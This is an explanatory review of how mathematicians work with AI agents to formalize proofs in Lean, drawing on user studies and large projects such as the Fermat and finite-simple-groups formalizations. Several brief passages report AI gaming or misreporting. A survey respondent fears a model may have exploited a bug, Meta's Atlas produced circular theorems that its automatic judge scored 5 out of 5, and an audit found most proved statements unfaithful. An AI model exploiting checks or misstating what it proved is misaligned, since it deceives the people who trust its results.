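The acknowledgments of *Order closure, order adherence and Fatou norms* (2026) describe two rounds of formalization. In March, one collaborator formalized the main result of one section with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The group later formalized the whole paper with GPT-5.6 Sol, using the Banach lattice library. Both the model and the library had changed by then, so it is unclear from the paper which change mattered more.

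*Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a similar change in a different field. In early April, Armstrong and a collaborator had finished formalizing a classical theory of partial differential equations, and Armstrong didn't expect to be formalizing new research papers by the end of the year. By October, Armstrong and collaborators had formalized several large results on fluids and diffusion within two to three weeks. One was a 145-page research paper, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. Another, on solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. The line counts measure how much the models wrote and don't indicate its quality, but both formalizations took far less time than the month that a member of Taylor's group, working by hand, had needed for one classical theorem in 2025.

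### How much the conversations changed

| Project | People | Time | Lean produced | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brascamp–Lieb | a mathematician and a Lean expert | under two weeks, intermittent | over 8,000 lines | the plan, and the handling of number types |
| Durfee identity | one mathematician | three sessions | four main files | the choice of definitions, and one wrong target |
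| Kakeya | a team, then one person | May to September | about 650,000 lines | definitions and theorem statements |
| Phase retrieval (first stability result) | several mathematicians | under 72 hours | not reported | the strategy and the details of the proof |

Only Patel and colleagues counted their messages, of which there were 28. One corrected a serious mistake, a few settled a definition that everything else depended on, and the rest were approvals. Nobody knows whether Lea would have chosen worse definitions without those approvals. The Kakeya team worked with its agents for months, but the interventions that Asher and colleagues single out are corrections to four statements.

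In both projects, people contributed most by saying what the theorem should be. The phase-retrieval group had the longest conversations, which often went on for months when a problem was difficult, and these conversations also changed the mathematics. The group recognized a good idea in a bad proof and rejected many bad ideas. The difference probably has less to do with the software than with the problems. The Durfee identity and the Kakeya theorem already had proofs on paper, so the agents needed little advice about how to argue, while the stability problem had no proof when the conversation began.

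The Kakeya project comes closest to a comparison, because the same theorem went through a phase with close supervision and a phase with very little. But the model, the number of agents and the state of the project also changed between the two phases. Patel and colleagues could have run a cleaner test on the Durfee identity with little extra work, by giving the mathematician's outline to the same model again with nobody answering its questions and comparing the results.

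All four accounts are also about projects that succeeded. De Dios Pont and colleagues say they had many more failures than successes, but they don't say how many problems they tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate even from their account.

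## Do people do better with this kind of help?

The best direct evidence is a small experiment from the summer of 2025, in which seven people formalized mathematics in Lean with and without AI tools. They formalized more of it correctly with the tools but weren't clearly faster. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with today's agents.

### Where the time goes

In *QED in Context*, Shi, Torczon and colleagues (2025) watched 30 people, half using Rocq and half using Lean, work on their own projects for about an hour each and explain what they were doing as they went. Part of the paper is about "conversing with the prover", which means typing a command, reading what the proof assistant prints and working out what went wrong, not talking to a chatbot.

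Eighteen of the 30 users had trouble at some point because they knew which step they wanted but not how to write it. One Lean user wanted to split a proof into cases by the length of a list. The command `cases p.length` led to a goal that could not be proved, because it dropped the fact that the length was zero. Writing `cases h : p.length` would have kept that fact, but the user didn't know this and found another route. The same user spent 15 minutes searching for a lemma before concluding that Mathlib didn't have it. A Rocq user said that half of the working time went to finding out why the program wouldn't do something obvious.

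Language models can take over much of this, since a lot of it is syntax and search. But 14 of the participants also discovered, partway through a proof, that the statement they were proving had to change. Two of them reached a case that required proving `False`, which led them to find mistakes in their own lemmas. Someone who hands the whole proof to an agent never sees that goal and depends on the agent to report the problem.

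Shi and colleagues wanted to describe how people work, so they didn't measure speed or accuracy. Three participants used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, and accepted about 4, 7 and 18 of its suggestions. The researchers didn't examine what difference Copilot made.

### Helpful answers that were wrong

In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked people how much chatbots helped them, which is easier than measuring the effect. On a platform called CheckMate, volunteers from undergraduates to professors tried to prove undergraduate theorems with a chatbot's help, in up to 20 exchanges per theorem. They worked with three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4) without knowing which was which. Afterwards they scored every reply from 0 to 6 for correctness and, separately, for helpfulness, and no proof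 assistant checked the replies or the proofs.

Across 261 exchanges, correctness and helpfulness scores mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.83. But one reply got 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness because, among its many errors, it outlined a correct proof and named the theorem the proof needed. That rating seems fair, and the phase-retrieval group later got a research result out of a similarly flawed proof. Other replies were entirely correct but only moderately helpful, often because they were far too long.

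Before each conversation, participants stated how confident they were that they could prove the theorem alone. Some who had little confidence later rated an incorrect reply as completely correct. Someone who makes this mistake will report that the tool was helpful, which is a reason to be wary of studies that rely only on users' reports.

The models in CheckMate are long out of date, but people probably still find it hard to check a proof they couldn't have written. The students who used LeanSide more often made the opposite mistake, but they were judging single steps, not whole proofs.

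### Six problems, with and without tools

Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, graded people's work instead of asking them how well it had gone. Between May and August 2025, they gave seven people six problems, each with a proof in ordinary language, and asked them to write both the statement and the proof in Lean. All seven used Lean at least once a month, and three called themselves beginners and four advanced or expert.

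| Problem | What it asks | What makes it awkward in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | find all solutions of 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15) | the solver has to decide how to express the answer |
| Analysis | prove Cauchy's mean value theorem (the problem didn't name it) | not much, for anyone who finds it in Mathlib |
| Sequences | count the sequences whose i-th term is the number of multiples of i among the terms | checking many obvious facts about finite sets |
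| Geometry | find an angle in an isosceles triangle | proving that a point used in the proof exists |
| Topology | prove that an open part of a Baire space (one where countably many dense open sets always have a dense intersection) is also one | working with the definition of a subspace |
| Tiling | count the ways to cover a 2 × 3 board with two dominoes and two single squares | stating the problem at all |

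Each participant spent one week on three problems without AI and another week on the other three with any AI tools they liked. Collins, Frieder and colleagues chose at random whether the week with AI came first, and matched the two sets of problems for difficulty. Participants could use the Lean compiler and ordinary web searches in both weeks.

An attempt counted as correct only if the statement and the proof were both right. On the number theory problem, one participant proved roughly this:

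```lean
example (x : ℤ) : 12 * x ≡ 9 [ZMOD 15] → ∃ n : ℤ, x = 5 * n + 2
```

The notation `≡ ... [ZMOD 15]` means that two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 15. The theorem is true, but it shows only that every solution has the form 5n + 2, not that every number of that form is a solution. The full answer needs `↔` in place of `→`, so the grader marked the attempt as incorrect.

Access to AI tools raised the probability of a correct formalization by 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. There were 21 attempts with tools and 21 without, so the increase amounts to about six more correct formalizations. Nobody solved the geometry problem in either week.

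The experiment was too small to show whether the tools saved time or added it. An attempt took 6.6 minutes longer with tools on average, but the interval runs from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer. The screen recordings total more than 80 hours, or around two hours per attempt, so the tools could have cut the time by more than a third or increased it by nearly half.

### Three ways of using the same tools

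Six of the seven participants used more than one AI tool. Collins, Frieder and colleagues watched some of the recordings and saw three quite different ways of working.

Five people wrote most of the Lean themselves, using AI to finish lines or find lemmas and often rejecting its suggestions. Two of them, a beginner and an expert, solved the tiling problem this way. Both typed comments into the file describing what they wanted next, then waited for Copilot's suggestion.

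One participant left nearly everything to the models. They pasted the number theory problem into ChatGPT and Claude and spent about an hour copying the models' answers into Lean and Lean's errors back into the chats. Later, in one five-minute stretch, they asked Copilot eight times to finish the proof and accepted seven of the results unchanged. The formalization was correct, but it took about three times as long as the average for that problem, and the participant apologized in a comment for how ugly it was. They solved none of the other five problems.

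The last participant used nine tools and changed approach often. On the number theory problem, they had Kimina, a model trained to write Lean, produce a statement, which they corrected by hand. They asked Copilot about notation, took tactics from Lean Copilot, had Claude rewrite part of the proof, and went back to Kimina for a complete one. Half a minute later they started deleting, and they wrote most of the final proof themselves. It was much simpler than anything the models had offered, because the tactic `omega`, which settles arithmetic statements about whole numbers, proved most of it. Counting the AI-written lines in the finished file would reveal almost none of this process, although the models may still have helped the participant see what the proof needed.

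We can't conclude that leaving the work to the models is a bad strategy. The person who did so had limited experience of both Lean and mathematics, and might have solved nothing without help. They also spent an hour copying error messages between windows, which agents now do by themselves.

### How much seven people can show

The accuracy result is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the interval is probably too narrow. The 42 attempts came from only seven people. The statistical model allowed for differences in skill and problem difficulty, but it assumed that the tools help everyone equally, which is hard to believe given how differently the participants used them. If the benefit varies from person to person, these attempts are much weaker evidence of how much the next formalizer would benefit than 42 independent attempts would be.

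The participants were mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, so the results may not apply to senior mathematicians. Because the problems came with their proofs, the experiment tested translation into Lean, which is only one part of what the phase-retrieval group did in their conversations. Collins, Frieder and colleagues acknowledge that offering AI tools for a week may have led people to use them more than they otherwise would.

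The larger problem is that the experiment predates today's agents. Participants used chatbots, autocomplete and search engines, and they complained that models invented tactics and confidently gave wrong answers. One wrote that the tools were "mostly unable to prove even very simple things". Another wanted a tool that would work on a lemma marked `sorry` in the background while they continued with the main theorem, and agents now ordinarily do this. Since an agent has proved every problem in a Putnam competition, today's agents could probably formalize most of these six problems unaided. The experiment compared people with and without tools but did not test the tools alone, which would have been pointless in 2025 but is now the most important comparison.

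A similar experiment with a program verifier had a similar result. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer writes down what the code should do, and an automatic prover checks that it does. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, a paper from January 2026, describes an experiment in which seven master's students did three tasks with an AI assistant and three without, with up to 15 minutes per task. They succeeded in 85.7 percent of the tasks with the assistant and 42.1 percent without it, and their average time was 6.2 minutes with it and 11.1 without.

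The 42.1 percent figure doesn't quite fit the design. Seven students doing three tasks each make 21 attempts, but 42.1 percent is 8 out of 19, so two attempts without the assistant may be missing from the count. The gap is still large. But Dafny does most of the proving itself, and these were short textbook programs, so the time saved may not carry over to mathematics in Lean.

### What people wanted to keep for themselves

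After the experiment, in October and November 2025, Collins, Frieder and colleagues asked a wider group how they would like to use AI. They recruited through mailing lists, the social network X and professors who teach Lean. Forty people answered, and 31 remained after the researchers excluded those who had no experience with formalization or gave no substantial answers. Of these, 27 answered the questions about what should and shouldn't be automated.

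Nineteen of the 27 wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but only 11 mentioned wanting it for discovering proofs. A third wanted formalization automated completely (the paper isn't clear whether this is a third of the 27 or of the 19). Eighteen wanted to keep control of the strategy or the creative part of the work while using AI for the rest, and four never wanted to use AI. So 22 of the 27 wanted to keep at least some control.

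Their reasons varied. One respondent was happy for a model to write routine code and recall lemma names, but wanted the central idea to remain their own, since they would learn nothing from a finished proof they didn't understand. An expert in formalization wanted tools that followed their design for definitions and proofs, because a good design keeps a project easy to maintain. Another worried less about control than about having to check constantly whether a model had exploited a bug, because the checking could take longer than doing the work by hand.

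The main complaint was that the tools were unreliable, and it came largely from people who used them anyway. Of the respondents who sometimes or always used AI, 73 percent were frustrated by it. About a fifth of those who described their frustrations had complaints specific to formalization, such as code that didn't match their style or tools that were hard to connect to their editor. Users most liked that AI saved time and spared them tedious work.

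Patel and colleagues support Lea's design by citing the 66.7 percent of respondents (eighteen people) who wanted to keep control. The survey is decent evidence that many people who formalize want this control, but it can't show that they work better when they have it. The researchers also had to sort free-form answers into categories, sometimes by guessing what a respondent meant. The answers date from when agents were just beginning to spread, and only four respondents mentioned using Claude Code.

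### Agents choose different work

As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no published trial in which people worked with agents in a proof assistant and a comparison group did not. The closest thing is a simulation in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026), which used the recorded histories of nine Lean projects, more than 6,000 saved changes in all. For each change, Gyevnár and DeDeo gave an agent the project as it stood beforehand, asked it to take the next step, and compared its choice with what people had done. They used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

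The agents mostly filled gaps. Depending on the model, 59 to 92 percent of the definitions and lemmas they modified contained a `sorry`, compared with 19 percent of those people modified. People also deleted at 8 to 86 times the agents' rate. People's typical edit to something that already existed was about 20 characters long, while the agents' typical edits ranged from 84 to 150. People tended to change several connected parts of a project at once, while the agents tended to change one part in isolation.

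The agents' choices make some sense, because a `sorry` is the only explicit sign of unfinished work in a Lean file. But people leave a `sorry` for different reasons. Twelve of the 30 people that Shi and colleagues watched used `sorry` or its Rocq equivalent to postpone a goal, in some cases to settle the structure of the argument first. An agent that fills such a gap may be proving a lemma that the person was about to change.

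Nobody in the simulation was working with an agent, so the simulation can't show whether the difference helps or hurts. People may want an assistant that does the tedious jobs they put off, and most of the survey respondents asked for roughly that. The instruction was also deliberately vague, and an agent told to reorganize a section would presumably delete more.

### When the aim is to learn

A student who gets help with one proof also has to be able to write the next one alone. The most useful evidence comes from *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), a study in a discrete mathematics course with 308 students at an American university. The researchers gave volunteers from the course a system called GPTutor, which has two parts. In the first, students pasted in a written proof, and the system highlighted particular passages and commented on them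 and on the proof as a whole. This part worked from the instructor's solution and allowed no conversation. The second part was a chatbot instructed to ask guiding questions and withhold answers. Neither part used a proof assistant, so the feedback came from a language model's judgment.

Chen and colleagues randomly divided 155 students into two groups. One group got GPTutor after the first midterm exam and the other after the second. Between the exams, the group with access scored 2.7 points higher on homework, after adjustment for earlier homework scores (interval 0.3 to 5.1). The difference disappeared once both groups had access.

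The exams showed no such benefit. The second midterm was the only exam for which one group had access to GPTutor while preparing and the other did not. Students with access scored 2.3 points lower on it, after adjustment for the first midterm. This difference could easily be due to chance. Based on the reported p-value of 0.134, the plausible range is from about 5 points lower to 1 point higher, so a large benefit on that exam is unlikely. Both groups could use ChatGPT or anything else outside exams, which makes any effect of GPTutor harder to see.

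Homework scores improved but exam scores didn't, which isn't surprising. GPTutor's reviewer compared a student's draft with the official solution, so the student could correct the mistakes it pointed out without learning to find them. Homework scores also had little room to rise, since both groups averaged above 96 percent.

#### Chatting compared with feedback on a proof

Chen and colleagues then looked at the period before the third midterm, when everyone had both tools. Students who used the chatbot more scored lower on that exam, even after adjustment for their second midterm scores and their confidence in their own ability. The association was about 3 points for every 100 additional uses. Students who asked for more reviews of written proofs did not score clearly better or worse.

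This study can't establish whether chatting harms learning or whether feedback on written work is harmless, because Chen and colleagues randomly assigned only the date of access, and each student decided how much to use each tool. Students with less confidence or lower scores on the second midterm used both tools more. A student who fell behind after that exam would probably ask the chatbot more questions and also do worse on the next exam, even if using the chatbot did no harm. Adjusting for one earlier exam and one questionnaire can't rule this out. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the result as cause and effect, and suggest comparing students who have only the proof reviewer with students who have both tools.

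The two associations may not differ much. The estimate for proof reviews is slightly positive but very imprecise, so the lack of a clear effect is not evidence that there is none.

*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, covers the same course and students, so it isn't a second experiment. It also analyzes the final exam, where chatbot use was no longer significantly associated with scores. Less confident students used the proof reviewer more, and this was associated with better results. The link between chatbot use and lower scores therefore appeared for one exam but not the next, which is another reason not to rely on it.

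The two papers also describe the chatbot differently. According to the 2025 paper, a student who kept asking for the answer could get it. For the 2026 paper, the team checked 80 randomly chosen sessions and found that the chatbot had followed its instructions in every one, although some students had tried hard to get solutions. Both accounts can be true if such persistent students were rare.

In interviews with 19 students, 13 said that the system had improved their understanding. Twelve found its feedback shallower than a teaching assistant's, or less in line with what the course expected. Five worried about relying on it, especially on the chatbot. One of them said, "I don't spend as much time trying to figure out where to start". Finding where to start is a large part of the skill of writing proofs, and homework scores would not show this loss of practice.

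A language model's feedback on a proof can also be wrong. In *When LLMs Help* (2026), a case study from another undergraduate proof course, a model and the teaching assistants disagreed substantially about grades, although the assistants did find its comments useful for work with major errors. LeanSide relies on Lean for its verdicts, but nobody has tested whether students who use it do better on an exam they take alone.

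## How much of the work should be left to the machine?

Builders of these systems disagree about when a person should be involved. Lea and MathCoPilot let a mathematician direct the argument while the agents are making it, and most people who answered that part of the 2025 survey wanted to keep such control. Asher and colleagues started from much the same idea, building Fuse around a person who checks each step, and used it for months on the Kakeya theorem. They write that unmonitored swarms of agents eventually became more effective than user-guided agents. They now think people should "set standards, not review every step".

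The standards describe what needs formalizing and what a good formalization looks like, including how to choose definitions and state results. People would still review definitions, main theorem statements and each release, but not the lemmas in between.

### Reading 650,000 lines

Their main argument is a calculation. The Kakeya development has about 650,000 lines of Lean, so an engineer who reads 10,000 lines a day would need 65 working days to read it. In the final phase the project grew by 24,000 to 49,000 lines a day, depending on whether one counts code copied from other branches, so each day of writing added two to five days of reading.

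Even this estimate is optimistic, because reading 10,000 lines in an eight-hour day leaves less than three seconds for each line. A minute per line may be closer to how people read unfamiliar mathematics, and at that speed the job takes more than five working years.

So nobody can check every line, but a person can still direct the argument, because directing it need not take more effort as the proof gets longer. In the Durfee project, the mathematician sent Lea 28 messages, mostly approvals of definitions, and the effort would have been much the same if the proofs had been ten times as long. In MathCoPilot, a person picks one of several strategies, which may take minutes whether the proof then needs 500 lines or 500,000. The calculation is therefore a good reason not to have people approve every lemma, but it gives little reason to leave the choice of strategy to the machine.

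Asher and colleagues also say that a separately maintained blueprint adds work, falls out of date and constrains how agents divide up the problem. They expect a graph of Lean statements, which agents extend as they go, to work better. They base this on experience rather than measurement. If they are right, a person who insists on a particular plan may slow the proof down. Liu and colleagues, however, report that an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, tended to get stuck on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities when it had no blueprint. Both accounts may be accurate, because agents have become much better at long tasks.

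### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The best evidence for leaving more to the agents comes from Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had written a complete formal proof of it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard began a multi-year project at Imperial College London to formalize it.

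People contributed almost no mathematics during the run. According to Anthropic's timeline of the project, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, sent occasional instructions about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, or one every half minute around the clock. A person could not have approved each statement at that speed, even without reading the proofs.

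The agents reviewed one another's statements instead, so much of the run was still a conversation, but without a person. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. That evening an agent objected to a different lemma, and the agent that had approved it found its own mistake. It had cancelled a multiplication in a setting where different things can have the same multiple, as on a 12-hour clock, where 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 both come to 2. The whole proof was finished an hour and a half later.

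Lean would never have accepted a proof of either false lemma, so these reviews prevented wasted work and did not make the final theorem more certain. However, the agents caught, without help, the kind of error that people had to catch in the Kakeya project.

The claim that people wrote no mathematics holds only for the 11 days. The agents built on Mathlib, followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another one. Early runs failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating. The work succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had designed. Moving it was probably the most important human decision in the project, and it concerned how agents share work rather than how the proof should go.

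Anthropic has since repeated the exercise with even less steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents, one leader and 999 helpers, proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. They had only general tools and a shared database, without Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. The leader did receive 19 automatic messages with the time remaining and encouragement to continue.

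This team started with more, however. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas from the first run. Asher and colleagues recommend a similar approach, fixing the definitions and main statements in advance and leaving everything else to the agents. The run is good evidence that agents can fill in a correct outline without supervision. It can't show whether Peng's occasional instructions helped, because the model, the number of agents and the starting material also changed.

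### Fifteen thousand pages about finite groups

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, and the classification theorem lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of agents wrote in 24 days.

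People were more involved here than in the Fermat run. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics. They gave the agents an initial blueprint based on 139 papers and books, and Axiom's engineers and mathematicians then directed the work.

The published proof contained errors. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, besides many misprints and missing assumptions. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese press account on the site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the agents found a claim in a 1986 proof of this theorem that fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. To repair the proof, the project worked out a new theorem with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in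 the classification.

When a source is wrong, translating it faithfully doesn't help. Lean can reject the faulty step, but someone has to find out whether the theorem is still true and look for another way to prove it. The agents evidently did part of this, and the specialists' help suggests that a person with deep knowledge of the subject is still most useful at such points.

A system called FormaTheoria gives people that job by stopping at doubtful points and passing the questions to them. Han (韩, 2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes how a team centred on Tsinghua University built it to formalize the classification from the original literature. Between January and August 2026 it proved four major theorems on the way to the classification, in 994,000 lines of code. One is the Feit–Thompson theorem, that every finite group with an odd number of elements breaks down into simple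 groups of prime size. Fifteen people had taken six years to formalize that theorem by hand.

FormaTheoria wrote about 5,000 lines a day, slow enough for a person reading at Asher and colleagues' rate to keep up. Axiom's agents wrote about 1.8 million. Some of the gap comes from FormaTheoria stopping for human judgment, but the two projects probably also differed greatly in computing power and in the models they used. Even FormaTheoria was far faster than people working alone.

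### What a person still has to read

The length of a proof is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. The table uses the same rate of 10,000 lines a day. It also adds a project that Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced in November, a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

| Formalization | Lines of Lean | Time to read them all | What a person must read to know what it proves |
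|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | 13 million | 3.6 years | one line, in Mathlib's terms |
| Fermat, second run | about 1.9 million | six months | the same line |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | almost 12 years | a short statement and about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Stacks Project | 16 million | 4.4 years | every definition and theorem that someone wants to use |

Fermat's Last Theorem is an ideal case for autonomy. Mathlib already contained the statement, and comparator confirmed that the agents had proved that exact statement. They could define everything else however they liked, because a bad definition could only have made their work harder. The second proof also shows that line counts partly measure how wordy the agents are.

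In a library, by contrast, no final theorem depends on all the parts, and people may build on any of them. Axiom links every Lean declaration to the matching entry in the Stacks Project, so a reader can at least compare the two where it matters. Asher and colleagues report that experts found serious faults in Meta's Atlas within hours of its release. Some theorems included their own conclusion as an assumption, and Atlas's automatic judge had given 5 out of 5 to a circular reduction.

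Even those who want the agents to do nearly everything therefore leave the statements to people. Asher and colleagues cite Klowden and Tao's *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) for the same conclusion, that formal verification can't rule out mistakes in translating the intended statement, so people still have to review the translation. People still disagree about whether a person who has approved the statements should also have a say in the proof. The Fermat runs suggest that this is optional for theorems with a good written proof, but the phase-retrieval group's experience suggests that it can be decisive when there is no proof yet, although GPT-6 Astra has also settled a few open problems alone.

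### Prove2Me and many people's agents

Lea, MathCoPilot and Fuse all have one person or team in charge. Prove2Me, the platform behind the first Fermat proof, can spread the work among people who never speak to each other. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prove2Me*, someone launches a "mission" with a goal, the definitions it needs and some milestone lemmas. People review only this core. The review matters because an audit cited in the paper found that only about 43 percent of a set of proved statements were faithful. Anyone with an agent can then work on any open statement, without knowing Lean or even the mathematics.

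An agent that can't prove a statement can post a proof sketch that relies on smaller unproved statements, much like the Lean sketches in MathCoPilot. Each smaller statement becomes a new task that someone else's agent can take. Once every task below a theorem is complete, the theorem counts as proved. Fermat's Last Theorem therefore counted as proved within seconds after the last open lemma was proved, at ten in the evening on 17 August.

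Each statement in Prove2Me has a description in ordinary language, and the platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so agents can work in parallel and find results to reuse. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind the platform, calls the resulting structure a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Asher and colleagues give it as an example of a graph that could replace the blueprint.

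Terence Tao predicted something like this in 2014, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). He told a panel that mathematicians might one day work with hundreds of others on a single project, and that computers might check the results instead of referees. This met with more disbelief than anything else in the discussion. Tao was picturing human collaborators, whereas most of the contributors on Prove2Me can be AI agents.

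Contributors don't have to trust one another's proofs, because Lean checks them, but they do have to trust one another's sketches a little. A valid sketch can still rely on a false lemma, and other people's agents may then spend days trying to prove that lemma. The Fermat agents avoided much of this wasted work by reviewing statements before working on them. An open community would have to organize such reviews itself.

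A small test suggests that the arrangement doesn't need a laboratory's budget. Anthropic researchers connected agents on three personal subscriptions through Prove2Me, and in three days the agents proved Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. But the researchers were colleagues, so the test is little evidence of how well strangers would cooperate.

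Nobody on Prove2Me has to direct the whole argument. The person who launches a mission has the control that Asher and colleagues recommend. Each contributor can have the kind of conversation that Lea's designers want, but only about a small piece of the proof. This is efficient, but a finished proof may contain thousands of pieces that no one has seen together.

### Checked but not understood

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, regards that as a loss. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on the website Proofs and Prompts, responds to OpenAI's release of 722 papers. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". In Friedman's view, mathematicians know a theorem is true only when they have studied it and convinced themselves.

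Friedman's essay draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who tries to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who refuses to accept it until forced to. Mathematicians play both parts, in seminars or in their own heads. Lean does the skeptic's job mechanically, but people also learn from doubting a claim themselves. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail, and the failure convinces them that two is the most. Someone who relies on Lean instead of doubting the claim themselves learns only that it is true.

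Mathematicians have always relied on authority. Hardly anyone could have read all 15,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Huxiu, mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983 and filled the remaining gap only in 2004, with 1,221 more pages. Lean is an excellent authority by comparison, but this precedent is a better reason to trust that a result is true than to accept that nobody understands it. Someone had understood each part of the classification, and the original papers still exist, whereas a result that a model found and Lean checked may have no human reader.

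Even for Fermat's Last Theorem, the formal proof adds little besides certainty. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Anthropic doesn't think formal proofs should replace explanations that people can follow, but it expects that formal proofs may be the only practical way to keep up with what AI produces.

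Conversation could therefore be worthwhile even where it no longer speeds up proving. In the even-numbers example, an agent that tried both witnesses side by side would have returned a finished proof, and the student would never have seen the leftover equation or noticed that it fails when a and b are both 1. Working through that failure is a small version of Bessis's exercise. An agent that works alone goes through thousands of such failures without anyone learning from them.

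People can also discuss a proof with the machine after it is finished. On the sixth day of the Fermat run, a human reviewer commented on how the agents had proved a step that rests on work by Barry Mazur. An agent then reread the statements and concluded that the proof followed an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper, not the one from 1978 that it considered the usual choice. Lean had accepted the step hours earlier, but the agent identified the idea behind it only after the reviewer's comment.

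However, Lean doesn't check such explanations. Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematical claims in the agent reasoning it published, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes papers show that a written argument can differ from the formal proof. A fluent explanation can also make readers think they understand when they don't. Students using GPTutor did better on homework while they had its help, but not on the exam.

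A fair test would give two groups of mathematicians the same finished proof and written explanation, let one group also question an agent, and then ask both to find a planted error or extend the theorem to a new case. Anthropic has published a written walk-through of the Fermat proof along with the code, so some of the material already exists.
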